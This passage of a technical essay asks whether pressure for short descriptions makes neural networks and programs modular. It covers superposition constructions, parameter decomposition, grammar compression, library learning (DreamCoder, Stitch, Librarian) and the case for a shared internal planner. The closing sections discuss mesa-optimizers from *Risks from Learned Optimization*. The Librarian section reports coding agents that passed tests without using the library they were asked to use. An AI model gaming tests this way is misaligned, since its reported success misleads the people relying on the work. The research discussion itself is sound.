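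The lower bound comes from a counting argument like Ginsberg's. In a fixed architecture, different tasks need different parameters, so if there are $N$ possible tasks, almost all of them need at least about $\log_2 N$ bits of parameters. For example, there are $1000!$ ways to rearrange 1,000 features, so a network that performs a typical rearrangement needs about 8,530 bits. If its parameters are 8 bits each and form one square matrix, the layer needs at least 33 neurons. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that always get some inputs wrong, and obtained bounds of the same order. Their strongest bounds assume that the outputs come in a specified order.

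The number of features that $n$ neurons can represent may be exponential in $n$, but the number they can compute for these tasks is at most about $n^2/\log n$.

### Whether superposition shortens the description

The bound on parameter bits holds with or without superposition, so superposition can't take a network below it. Superposition could still shorten the description if networks without it were far above the bound.

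There are about $2^{18{,}929}$ lists of 1,000 ANDs on 1,000 features, so a typical list takes about 18,900 bits to describe. An ordinary network can use one neuron for each AND, and we can describe it by naming the two features that each neuron reads. Each name takes 10 bits, so the whole list takes 20,000 bits, plus a short routine that builds the neurons. For a typical list, no superposed network could have a description more than about 5% shorter. When $m'$ is large, the parameters in Adler and Shavit's construction take more bits than this kind of list, by a factor that grows like $\log m'$.

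The answer changes if the language requires a full table of weights. The ordinary network's table has a million entries, one for each pair of feature and neuron, and all but 2,000 are zero. Superposition uses the entries that would otherwise hold zeros, much as packing five turns into a byte uses combinations of bits that go unused when each turn is stored separately. It can therefore save neurons, and it can also save weights if the format must include the zeros, but it saves hardly any bits compared with a list of connections.

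A short program can use a loop for Hänni and colleagues' task, as it can for Strassen's multiplications, so using far fewer neurons doesn't make the program any shorter.

### Putting whole circuits into one network

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small neural networks. They estimated that a large network needs about $kTn$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, to contain $T$ small networks with $n$ parameters each, if at most $k$ of them are active on any run. The number that fit therefore grows with the large network's weights rather than its neurons, so doubling the width of every layer makes room for about four times as many.

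Their construction turned out to let errors grow too much over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, replaced it with one that keeps the errors under control. Each small circuit has layers of $d$ neurons, the large network has layers of $D$ neurons, and at most $z$ of the $T$ circuits are active at once. Suppose that $d$ is 10, $D$ is 10,000, $T$ is 3,000 and $z$ is 2. The circuits then have 30,000 neurons per layer in total, three times as many as the large network. The embedding works as follows:

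1. Divide each large layer into $d$ blocks, here ten blocks of 1,000 neurons. Put the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on. Two neurons from the same circuit then never overlap.
2. Represent each small neuron by several large ones in its block. Space them so that two small neurons never have more than one large neuron in common. In this example, a small neuron can have at most 18 copies.
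3. Recover a small neuron's value by averaging its copies.
4. Build the large weight matrix by adding one term for each circuit. The term reads that circuit's values from the previous layer, applies the circuit's own weights, and writes the results to the copies in the next layer.
5. Reshuffle the assignment at every layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep overlapping with the same neighbours.

If $w_t^l$ is the weight matrix of circuit $t$ in layer $l$, $U$ does the averaging, and $E$ does the copying, the large matrix from the second layer on is

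$$W^l=\sum_t E_t^l\,w_t^l\,U_t^{l-1}.$$

The construction requires $z$ to be much smaller than $D/d$, which is 1,000 here. It also requires inactive circuits to ignore small amounts of noise. To simplify the math, Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that inactive circuits output exactly zero and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, but they think a more complicated version could work without these assumptions.

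In the first layer, an active circuit suffers only from overlap with other active circuits, and the error in the example is about 0.03 if the signal has size 1. The main problem begins in the second layer. Signals leak from active circuits into inactive ones, whose weights are still part of the matrix, and then leak back into the active ones as noise. The error therefore depends on the total number of circuits:

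$$\text{error in layer } l\approx\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}\qquad(l\ge 2).$$

Ignoring constant factors, this gives about 0.08 in the second layer and 0.23 in the tenth. Without suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, or 1.7, at every layer. ReLU prevents this by keeping a neuron at zero when only inactive circuits use it and the leakage is small.

To keep even the worst errors below the signal, $T$ can be at most about $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constants are important for networks of realistic size. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-written weights for circuits that rotate pairs of numbers. According to a comment on that post, the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. Superposition also requires $T$ to exceed $D/d$, so the large network has to be more than about 250 times as wide as each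 circuit to meet both conditions.

In the example, mixing the circuits saves neurons but not weights. The 3,000 circuits have a total of 300,000 weights per layer, while the large network's matrix for each layer has 100 million. Running the circuits separately would take three times as many neurons but, without the zeros, less than a three-hundredth as many weights. A short program could store the 300,000 weights and build the large matrix from them by the steps above. Its text would then be divided into separate circuits, even though the network it builds mixes them on the same neurons.

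Bushnaq and Mendel note that the large network's description generally can't be shorter than the small networks' descriptions combined. Circuits that contain the same routine are an exception, but a program can share that routine without superposition.

### Whether trained networks compute this way

These constructions show what weights can do, but training might not find such weights. For a while, the best-known trained example was a small network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). It had 50 neurons and was trained to output each of 100 inputs plus its ReLU, with most inputs zero on any run. A network that handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

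Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network had a residual connection, a path that carries the input past the neurons and adds it to the output. Because the features had overlapping directions, this path leaked a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. The network reduced its error by compensating for the leaks. When the team removed the leaks, the trained networks did no better than the network that ignores half the inputs. When they took a network trained with leaks and continued training it without them, its error rose at once to 0.0833 or above.

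A 2026 follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removes the residual connection and trains on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half its features and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average square is 0.5 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half the features. The average fourth power is 0.5 for the first and about 0.41 for the second, so training on fourth powers favours spreading the error. With fourth powers, the 50 neurons did learn all 100 functions about equally well, and every other exponent above 2 that was tested led to the same kind of solution.

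In this network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, so a typical neuron serves about a dozen features. Copying the activity that feature $a$ produces onto the neurons for feature $b$ makes the network output $b$. A feature's identity therefore depends more on which neurons are active than on how strongly they respond. This code closely resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, although the task involves continuous numbers instead of logic.

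The trained network has 10,000 weights, but they contain little information. With the sets of neurons fixed, a version with three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's error. When well-chosen artificial sets replaced the learned ones, the ratio was 1.12. A loop that applies ReLU to each input would be shorter still, so a limit on program length alone would give no reason to use overlapping codes.

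It is less clear whether larger trained networks also give each circuit a small set of neurons. Linsefors expects them to, because every connection that carries signal also carries noise. In her preliminary experiments, networks with one layer of computation began to use small sets only when she added noise to the inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained to compute pairwise ANDs, whereas the theoretical constructions generally use sparse weights. The fourth-power network learned small sets without added noise, so noise may not be the only cause. All these experiments used very small networks.

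### Separating the circuits again

A neuron in Linsefors and Bushnaq's network belongs to many circuits, so dividing the network neuron by neuron wouldn't isolate any of them. But the weights are a sum in which each circuit has its own term. When only a few circuits are active, removing the terms for the others would hardly change the output. The circuits are therefore nearly modular in operation, although they interfere slightly with each other in ways that no interface specifies. If hundreds of circuits were active together, the interference would no longer be small, and the circuits couldn't be treated as separate modules.

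In a trained network, nobody knows the terms in advance. Braun and colleagues proposed finding them with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats the network's parameters as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors, called components. The split is chosen so that as few components as possible are necessary for any one input and each component is as simple as possible, meaning that it uses few directions in few layers. A component can therefore include small parts of many neurons across several layers.

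The minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of some data, motivates the method. However, the method minimises the description length of the components that the network uses on each input, averaged over the training data, rather than finding the shortest program for the whole network. A decomposition with thousands of components can still do well if each input needs only three.

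To choose the components for an input, the method estimates how much each one affects the output, keeps the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others. Braun and colleagues tested it on three small networks whose correct components they believed they knew. The method found the individual features in Elhage and colleagues' model, separate components for the 100 functions in the 50-neuron network, and functions spread over several layers. Bhagat and colleagues' result weakens the second test, since that network probably wasn't computing in superposition. The fourth-power network should be a better test, because we know much more about how its neurons are shared.

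Storing whole parameter vectors takes too much memory for larger networks, since each component is as large as the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 successor, divides each weight matrix into simpler matrices, each the product of one column and one row. It then removes random combinations of these matrices that seem unnecessary for an input, some only partially, and checks that the output stays about the same. Researchers used this family of methods to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models). They also applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 small.

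Removing parts at random can miss the most harmful combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combinations that damage the output most and train the decomposition to withstand them. They applied this version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and found parts with recognisable roles. Many of these parts were spread across several attention heads, the units that move information between words. In one case, they used these findings to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

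This is good evidence that some functions are separable even when they share neurons, but weaker evidence for the kind of modules relevant to the agent question. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, and their training rewards decompositions that fit this assumption. Also, being able to remove a part when it is idle doesn't show that it communicates through a narrow channel when active, and Wentworth's planner would have to meet both conditions.

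The separated description can also be longer than the original. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix contains one million numbers. Each of these simple matrices of the same size takes 2,000 numbers to describe, 1,000 for a column and 1,000 for a row. The method allows more than 1,000 of them, so a full decomposition could take over two million numbers. The description for a given input may be short, because most of the parts are inactive.

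### The cost of separate circuits, and entanglement without compression

Another approach is to keep circuits apart during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were much easier to understand. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but larger models had a better tradeoff between capability and interpretability. Keeping the circuits understandable remained difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

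The loss of capability doesn't isolate the effect of separating circuits, because a sparser network of the same size also has fewer parameters to train. The benefit of larger models is consistent with superposition mainly saving neurons, since a larger network has more room to keep its circuits apart. The results don't show that a program with separate circuits needs more bits.

A network can also be entangled without having compressed anything. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and the others came from ordinary training. The bred networks tended to represent each regularity of the picture once, and changing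 a single weight often changed one meaningful part of it. The trained networks had what the paper calls fractured entangled representations, in which information about one regularity appeared in several disconnected pieces and features that should have been independent affected each other.

This comparison covers only a few small networks and doesn't measure their description length. But a length cap would tend to remove duplication, so the trained networks' entanglement is not a sign that they are close to the shortest program. The better-organised network here seems to reuse more.

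## How compression can create modules

A program can drop a duplicated passage only if it can refer to the copy it keeps. One way is to name the passage and write the name wherever the passage used to be. This creates a reusable part that nobody designed. Several systems work like this, first on plain text and then on programs. The parts they produce are the most direct evidence for the claim that short descriptions contain shared modules.

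### Naming repeated text

Grammar compression replaces a repeated stretch of text with a new symbol and adds a rule that gives the symbol's meaning. The result is a grammar that generates exactly one text. Its size is the number of symbols on the right-hand sides of all its rules. Navarro (2020), in *Indexing Highly Repetitive String Collections*, illustrates this with the string "alabaralalabarda", which has 16 letters without the end marker he adds. Since "alabar" occurs twice, we can name it B and let C stand for the whole text:

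- B → a l a b a r
- C → B a l B d a

The two rules have six symbols each, so the grammar has size 12. Both rules still contain "al", and Navarro's grammar names that too:

- A → a l
- B → A a b a r
- C → B A B d a

The grammar now has a hierarchy, because C uses B and B uses A, but its size is still 12. Naming a two-letter stretch saves space only if the stretch is used at least three times, as with the two-instruction routines in the Uber app.

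Finding the smallest grammar for a text is NP-complete, but fast heuristics do well in practice. They find the parts by counting repetitions, without any information about what the text means.

### Copying without names

Lempel–Ziv compression, the basis of zip and gzip, shortens repetitive text without naming anything. It moves through the text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. In the version Navarro uses, each phrase is either a letter that has not appeared before or the longest possible copy of a stretch that starts earlier in the text. A copy needs only two numbers, a starting position and a length. The example string becomes ten phrases:

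a, l, a, b, a, r, ala, labar, d, a.

The phrase "labar" is a copy that starts at the second letter of the text, inside the stretch that B stands for in the grammar. A grammar can use B only as a whole, while a Lempel–Ziv phrase can start and stop anywhere.

This freedom makes a large difference for a text of 1,024 copies of "a". The first phrase is the letter itself, and the second is "start at position 1 and copy 1,023 letters". Only one letter exists when the copying begins, but the decoder copies one letter at a time, so it can copy letters it has just written. Two phrases would also be enough for a million letters. A grammar can define a symbol for "aa", another for two of those, and so on. It reaches 1,024 letters after ten rules of two symbols each, which gives a size of 20. Each further doubling of the text adds another rule.

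Let $z$ be the number of Lempel–Ziv phrases for a text of $n$ letters, and $g$ the size of its smallest grammar. Navarro gives the relation

$$z\le g=O\!\left(z\log\frac{n}{z}\right).$$

The first part holds because we can turn any grammar into a list of copies. We write out each named part the first time it occurs and replace every later occurrence with a copy of the first. This takes at most one phrase for each symbol in the grammar. Converting copies into named parts can lengthen the description by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In the example, $z\log_2(n/z)$ is 18, close to the 20 symbols that the doubling rules use. A hierarchy of named parts therefore never needs fewer symbols than unrestricted copying needs phrases, and it can need more.

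Navarro also reports which additions to grammars would remove their disadvantage. Loops help with simple runs, since a rule like "write a 1,024 times" has size 2. But for some texts, a grammar with loops is still larger than the Lempel–Ziv description by a factor of almost $\log n$. If rules can also take only the first or last few letters of another part, the smallest description is at most a constant times $z$. So the grammars were larger because they had to use each named part whole. This supports the argument for entanglement, at least for text, because a description can be much shorter when one part can use a piece of another.

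The difference is much smaller for ordinary repetitive files. Navarro compares six files, two each of DNA, natural language and source code. For the source code, the grammars have about 1.7 times as many symbols as there are Lempel–Ziv phrases. For the DNA and natural language, they have 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. One source-code file has 258 million characters, which reduce to 794,000 phrases or 1.37 million grammar symbols. The grammars came from a heuristic, so smaller ones may exist. A copied phrase also needs two numbers while a grammar symbol needs one, so the difference in bits is probably smaller and might disappear.

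Named parts also make the text easier to read piecemeal. If a grammar records how long each part is when written out, a program can find any letter in about $\log n$ steps by moving down through the rules. Nobody knows whether a Lempel–Ziv description allows similarly fast access without extra space, because a phrase may copy from a phrase that is itself a copy, and so on. However, a length cap ignores reading time, so it would not favour grammars for this advantage.

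### Learning a library of functions

A grammar rule always stands for the same letters, whereas a function can take arguments and so replace passages that are similar but not identical. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that builds a library of functions while it learns to solve small programming problems. Each problem consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers paired with the same lists sorted.

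DreamCoder repeats three steps. It searches for programs that solve the problems, looks for functions that would shorten those programs, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. For the second step, it looks for the library $L$ that minimises

$$\ell(L)+\sum_x \min_{\rho}\ \ell(\rho\mid L).$$

Here $\ell(L)$ is the length of the library, $x$ runs over the solved problems, and $\rho$ runs over ways of writing the solution to $x$. The last term is the length of that solution when it can call the functions in $L$. For problems without exact answers, another term measures how well the program fits the data. A new function therefore has to pass the same break-even test as any shared routine.

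The minimum over rewritings matters because programs often share structure that isn't visible in their original text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number, and both use only basic recursion. Ellis and colleagues report that there are about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite these programs within a few steps. DreamCoder stores them all compactly and finds a pair of rewritings with a large piece in common, the standard function map, which applies a given function to each element of a list.

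Stitch, a later tool, does only the library-building step, and does it much faster. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, give each candidate function $A$ a score equal to the total length it saves in a collection of programs $P$:

$$U(A)=\text{cost}(P)-\text{cost}(P\text{ rewritten with }A)-\text{cost}(A).$$

The worked example for Stitch has three small programs that each add 3 to a product somewhere, so Stitch proposes the function $f(a,b)=3+a\times b$. In the table below, each number, variable, operator and function name counts as one symbol, and brackets don't count.

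| Original | Symbols | Rewritten | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| map(3 + 4 × (3 + x), xs) | 9 | map(f(4, 3 + x), xs) | 7 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| (no library) | 0 | 3 + a × b | 5 |
| Total | 25 | | 24 |

Each use saves two symbols and the body of the function takes five, so the library shortens the total by one symbol. With only two of the programs, it would have lengthened the total by one. A simpler function that adds 3 to its argument would fit in four places, because the second program also contains "3 + x". It would save one symbol in each place and take three for its body, again saving one overall. A good function must be general enough to fit in many places and specific enough to replace a lot of text in each.

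To find the best candidate, Stitch starts with an empty template and fills it in piece by piece. Adding a piece never increases the number of places where the template fits. The total size of those places is therefore an upper limit on what any completed version could save, and Stitch discards a template once that limit falls below the best score so far. After choosing a function, Stitch rewrites all the programs and repeats the search, so later functions can call earlier ones.

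### What the learned libraries contain

DreamCoder worked on 218 list problems, half for training and half for testing, and added around 20 functions that form a hierarchy. It first learned filter, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test. It used filter to find the largest element, then used that function to find the $n$th largest. Its sorting program finds the largest number, the second largest and so on, and contains five function calls. The same program contains 32 calls when written with only the functions DreamCoder started with, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

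For text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 generated tasks and was tested on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40.

Other libraries contained functions for drawing polygons and spirals, and for building arches and staircases out of blocks. In physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and some general list functions, and learned 93% of 60 laws and identities. It built the basic operations on vectors, and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. In another experiment, it started with little more than recursion and a few functions from the 1959 version of Lisp, and solved all 20 introductory exercises in about five days on 64 processors. Its library was built around two functions: fold, which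 reduces a list to a single result, and unfold, which grows a list from a starting value. Programming theorists had already identified these as the most basic operations of their kind.

These gains don't come from the library alone, because the neural network also improves with training. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested versions of DreamCoder without the library or without the network, and versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without compressing them. The full system solved the most unseen problems in every domain. Deeper libraries also correlated with more solved problems (a correlation of 0.79). The library helps here mainly by making solutions shorter and so easier to find, which is a separate advantage from a small total length.

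Bowers and colleagues measured compression more directly. On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch's libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's, and Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster with about a hundredth of the memory. They also tested Stitch on eight larger collections, each of 250 drawing or building programs. Stitch learned at most ten functions from 80% of each collection, then used them to rewrite the other 20%. This shrank the unseen programs by factors ranging from 2.55 for castles to 11.57 for nuts and bolts. These factors leave out the length of the library, but they show that the functions generalised beyond the training programs. For nuts and bolts, the factor on the training programs was only slightly higher, at 12.00.

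Stitch compares the text of programs, so it misses some regularities. For example, it misses that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, because the 2 is in a different place. It also can't invent some functions that take other functions as arguments, which is why DreamCoder sometimes did better on lists. Bowers and colleagues built a prototype that first rewrites the programs in one step, as DreamCoder does, and then searches for shared text. The prototype found all five standard list functions in their test in less than 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

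### Shared libraries for ordinary code

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Python programs. Its method, Librarian, rewrites a collection of programs around a common library. It groups similar programs in threes and asks a language model for eight rewritings of each group. It discards any that pass fewer tests than the originals and, of the rest, keeps the one with the shortest description.

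Kovačič and colleagues measure length by adding up how improbable the library is according to a language model and how improbable each program is given the library. Code that the model predicts well therefore counts as short, even if it has many characters. They chose this measure because the literally shortest program is often bad code. They mention Perl golf, a game in which players write the shortest Perl program they can for a task, with famously incomprehensible results.

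On collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the description length to 53% of the original and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) to 66%. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of the tests, somewhat more than the originals did. The libraries had about ten functions each, and about five programs called each function on average. However, 38% of the functions were used only once, so the libraries were not as short as possible when measured in plain symbols. Librarian saves new functions in case later programs can use them, which might explain some of the extra length.

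The coding agents of early 2025 did worse. On the contest problems, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the collections 7% longer by the same measure, while OpenAI's Codex shortened them by 17% but passed only 74% of the tests. On larger software projects, every reported attempt increased the description length, by 20% to 810%. Sometimes an agent wrote a library and imported it, but rewrote the same code instead of calling it. Newer agents may well do better, but the problem remains. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) cites a finding that agents can pass nearly every test without using the library they were asked to use. It proposes judging a library by the correctness and length of the programs other agents write with it, compared with an expert's version.

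To test whether people prefer the shorter result, Kovačič and colleagues showed four judges two rewritings of each of 19 cases and asked which was better. Description length under the language model predicted the judges' choices best, and the number of tokens was also a reasonable guide. The version with the shortest description length did not always have the fewest tokens. This is weak evidence that people prefer shorter rewritings, because the judges had co-written the paper, although they didn't know the scores, and were told to look for functions that other programs could reuse. They were also told that short main programs do not by themselves make a rewriting better.

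### What these languages leave out

All of these systems minimise some kind of description length and produce reusable functions, but they could share code only through named functions. DreamCoder and Stitch could define a function and call it. They could not copy 40 symbols from the middle of another program, or run the second half of an existing function. The results are therefore little evidence that compression itself creates modules, because entangled solutions were mostly unavailable and might have been shorter.

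Whether compression produces modules depends largely on the description language. Grammars and Lempel–Ziv compression both shorten a text by exploiting the same repetition in it. A grammar names the repeated parts and arranges them in a hierarchy, whereas Lempel–Ziv copies freely, so its copies overlap and don't follow the hierarchy's boundaries.

DreamCoder's language is universal, so a program in it could, in principle, unpack a file full of overlapping copies and run the result. But the programs would have to be long enough for the savings to exceed the length of the unpacker. Programs in Stitch's larger collections average only 76 to 189 symbols, and DreamCoder's problems are smaller still. Neither system would find an unpacker anyway, because DreamCoder considers only rewritings within three steps of a program it already has, and Stitch looks for matching pieces of text.

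The languages also make every shared piece a module. A library function receives arguments and returns a result, and it can't refer to its caller's private variables. Except in the drawing and building tasks, where functions affect a common pen or hand, the languages guarantee this boundary before any compression begins. Machine code doesn't guarantee it, so the routines outlined from the Uber app were shared but hardly modules.

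Two features of the experiments further favour shared parts. DreamCoder and Stitch discard functions that are useful for only one task, to avoid overfitting, even if those functions would reduce the total length. Each task also has its own program, which has to work separately from the others, so no search over these collections could find a shorter program that interleaves two tasks. A single agent's program, by contrast, could mix all its behaviours together.

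Librarian searches ordinary Python, which allows much messier sharing, but its measure of length has a similar bias. It counts code as shorter when a language model can predict it more easily. Language models learn mostly from code written by people, who divide it into functions with sensible boundaries, so code divided this way counts as short. If Librarian had measured plain length, it might have produced code somewhat closer to Perl golf, in which programmers write the shortest program they can.

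The content of the libraries is harder to attribute to the language. Nothing in DreamCoder's starting functions required it to separate the inverse-square law from gravity, or to build its list functions on fold and unfold. It added those parts because they made many solutions shorter. If a language provides functions and many tasks share a method, minimising length is a good way to find that method and write it once, and the method could just as well be a planner.

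## The description-length case for one shared planner

An agent that can reach many goals has many behaviours to encode, and each needs a way to get from a goal to an action. If the same method works for all of them, a short program should define it once, much as DreamCoder's library defined fold once and then called it from many solutions.

### Search as a compressed policy

The best-known version of this argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. They call a trained system that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. They argue that a mesa-optimizer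 is a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, because its program only has to contain a way to search for the policy, not the policy's details.

They illustrate this with a program that receives one long, complicated maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. Suppose the path passes 3,000 junctions with a choice of left or right at each. Storing the turns takes about 3,000 bits, whereas a routine that finds a path through any maze might take 600. Pressure for a short program could therefore produce a routine that solves every maze, even if training used only one.

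This saving depends on the program receiving the maze as input. If it had to store the maze, the stored maze and the search routine would together be a program that outputs the path, so they couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program. Search therefore compresses a policy only if it can use information that arrives at run time or that the program already stores for some other purpose, so a stored world model has to serve several tasks to be worth its length.

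Search can make a chess program shorter because one strategy, looking ahead with the help of heuristics (rules of thumb that direct the search), works in a vast number of positions. *Searching for Search*, a forum post from researchers at the company Conjecture, gives the example of a book of optimal chess openings. A program much shorter than the book could, in principle, find the same moves by looking ahead. Search doesn't shorten programs for every task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and search would not help a program reproduce randomly assigned labels.

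Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when training should produce a searcher. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a system that can apply $x$ bits of search for itself takes $f(x)$ of them. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

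$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

because training has to spread its tuning over all $N$ situations, while a searcher can direct everything at the one it is in. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $50x$. With ten situations, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, and spending everything on search gives 20. With 100 situations, tuning gives 10 bits and search still gives 20. The two are equal at 50 situations.

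Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. One of them, that policies for different situations have nothing in common, matters a lot for description length.

### One planner for many goals

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2022) extends the argument to a planner that accepts many goals. Wentworth expects training to favour compact policies and a varied environment to require general ones, which together favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones.

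Efficient search needs heuristics, which tend to be specialised. If every goal needed its own set, sharing the planner would save little description length. Wentworth replies that there are general ways to generate heuristics. The best-understood method is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path from any point a straight line to the exit, and comparing the lengths of these lines suggests which branches to explore first.

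He adds that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a shopping trip. In the post robot's building, "get to the right floor first" would help with almost every delivery, so the program could state it once for all of them.

Planning also creates subgoals. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind. A planner that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve it, but one built only for trips to Seattle can't. A general planner can therefore have many uses even in an agent with one final goal. It may have more if the agent has to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other people's planning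 could use the same machinery to plan for itself.

Thane Ruthenis commented that the world selects for generality because agents often face situations unlike any they have met before, so they can't have memorised even a nearly right response. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response survive. Wentworth agreed that this point was important and that his post had missed it. The argument would favour a planner even if program length didn't matter, but it applies only if the process that selects the agent tests it in unfamiliar situations.

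### How many tasks justify a planner

Suppose a planner takes 5,000 bits and a world model takes 20,000. Each task adds 80 bits, which state its goal and pass it through the planner's interface. Without a planner, each task needs a separate policy of 2,000 bits. These numbers are only illustrative, and no measurement lies behind them. For $n$ tasks, the two programs have lengths

$$25{,}000+80n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2{,}000n.$$

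The program with the shared planner is shorter if $n$ exceeds $25{,}000/1{,}920$, or about 13.02, which means 14 or more tasks. With 13 tasks, the separate policies are 40 bits shorter. With 100 tasks, the separate policies take 200,000 bits and the program with the shared planner takes 33,000.

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Change | Tasks needed for sharing to win |
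|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Goal and interface take 800 bits per task | 21 |
| Planner takes 50,000 bits | 37 |
| World model takes 200,000 bits | 107 |
| Separate policies take 500 bits each | 60 |
| Separate policies take 200 bits each | 209 |
| Separate policies take 100 bits each | 1,251 |
| Separate policies take 80 bits or less each | Sharing never wins |

Interface overhead has little effect on how many tasks it takes to justify a shared planner. Increasing the overhead tenfold, to 800 bits, raises the threshold only from 14 tasks to 21, because 800 bits is still much less than the 2,000-bit policy it replaces. The length of that policy matters far more. If each task needs only a 100-bit rule, even a thousand tasks don't justify a planner.

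### Heuristics that share pieces

A program could store its facts and rules of thumb once and combine them differently for each task, without any general planner. This is a more serious alternative to a shared planner than 14 separate policies, since a short program is unlikely to contain 14 policies with nothing in common.

Suppose this rival has the same 20,000 bits of facts and another 1,500 bits of shared heuristics. Each task then takes $h$ bits to state its goal, select the right heuristics and handle exceptions. The program with a planner is shorter if

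$$n>\frac{3{,}500}{h-80}.$$

If $h$ is 300, the program with the shared planner is shorter once there are at least 16 tasks. That threshold rises to 51 tasks if $h$ is 150 and to 176 if $h$ is 100. If the rival can add each task with 80 bits or fewer, the program with the planner is never shorter.

Altair's rule for mazes without loops, "keep to the left wall", is a shared heuristic that gets the robot to any destination it can recognise on arrival. A program built on this rule is shorter than one with a planner, however many destinations there are. The planner can be the better choice only if the score depends on something the rule ignores, such as the length of the trip. Many tasks therefore justify a shared planner only if they are too varied or too demanding for a handful of rules.

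If they are, keeping $h$ small is hard without something that does a planner's job. A program that can handle a new task with little more than the bits that state its goal must already have a method for turning goals of that kind into suitable actions. If that method returns plans, it is a planner in Wentworth's sense, however it works inside. The rival might choose one action at a time without ever forming a complete plan, but it would still use one method for many goals.

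In an earlier forum discussion, Wentworth argued that an explicit search with simple objectives is much more compact than a large set of computations that particular situations trigger. One participant replied that a program can compress its objectives in the same way as its plans. It can store elements and assemble them into a mix of goals that suits its current surroundings, instead of storing a fixed goal. The post robot might combine elements for speed, battery charge and the safety of passers-by differently in a crowded corridor and an empty one. This participant accepted that the agent does some kind of search and disputed only what it searches for. In the sum, such a scheme would reduce the 80 bits per task but would still need the planner.

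Some of the disagreement was also about terminology. Wentworth expects a planner to use heuristics and stored solutions to common subproblems. Since situations trigger those too, another participant asked whether the two of them still disagreed.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, published on LessWrong in March 2026, proposes a rival that looks less like a planner. It tries to explain why the language models of early 2026 were so capable without seeming to be relentless optimizers. It suggests that a model contains an enormous collection of shallow circuits in superposition, and that a shallow selection process chooses which to use. The circuits can form chains because each accepts the kind of input that the others produce. The main evidence is an informal observation that models stuck on a problem often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a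 failure to devise a new one.

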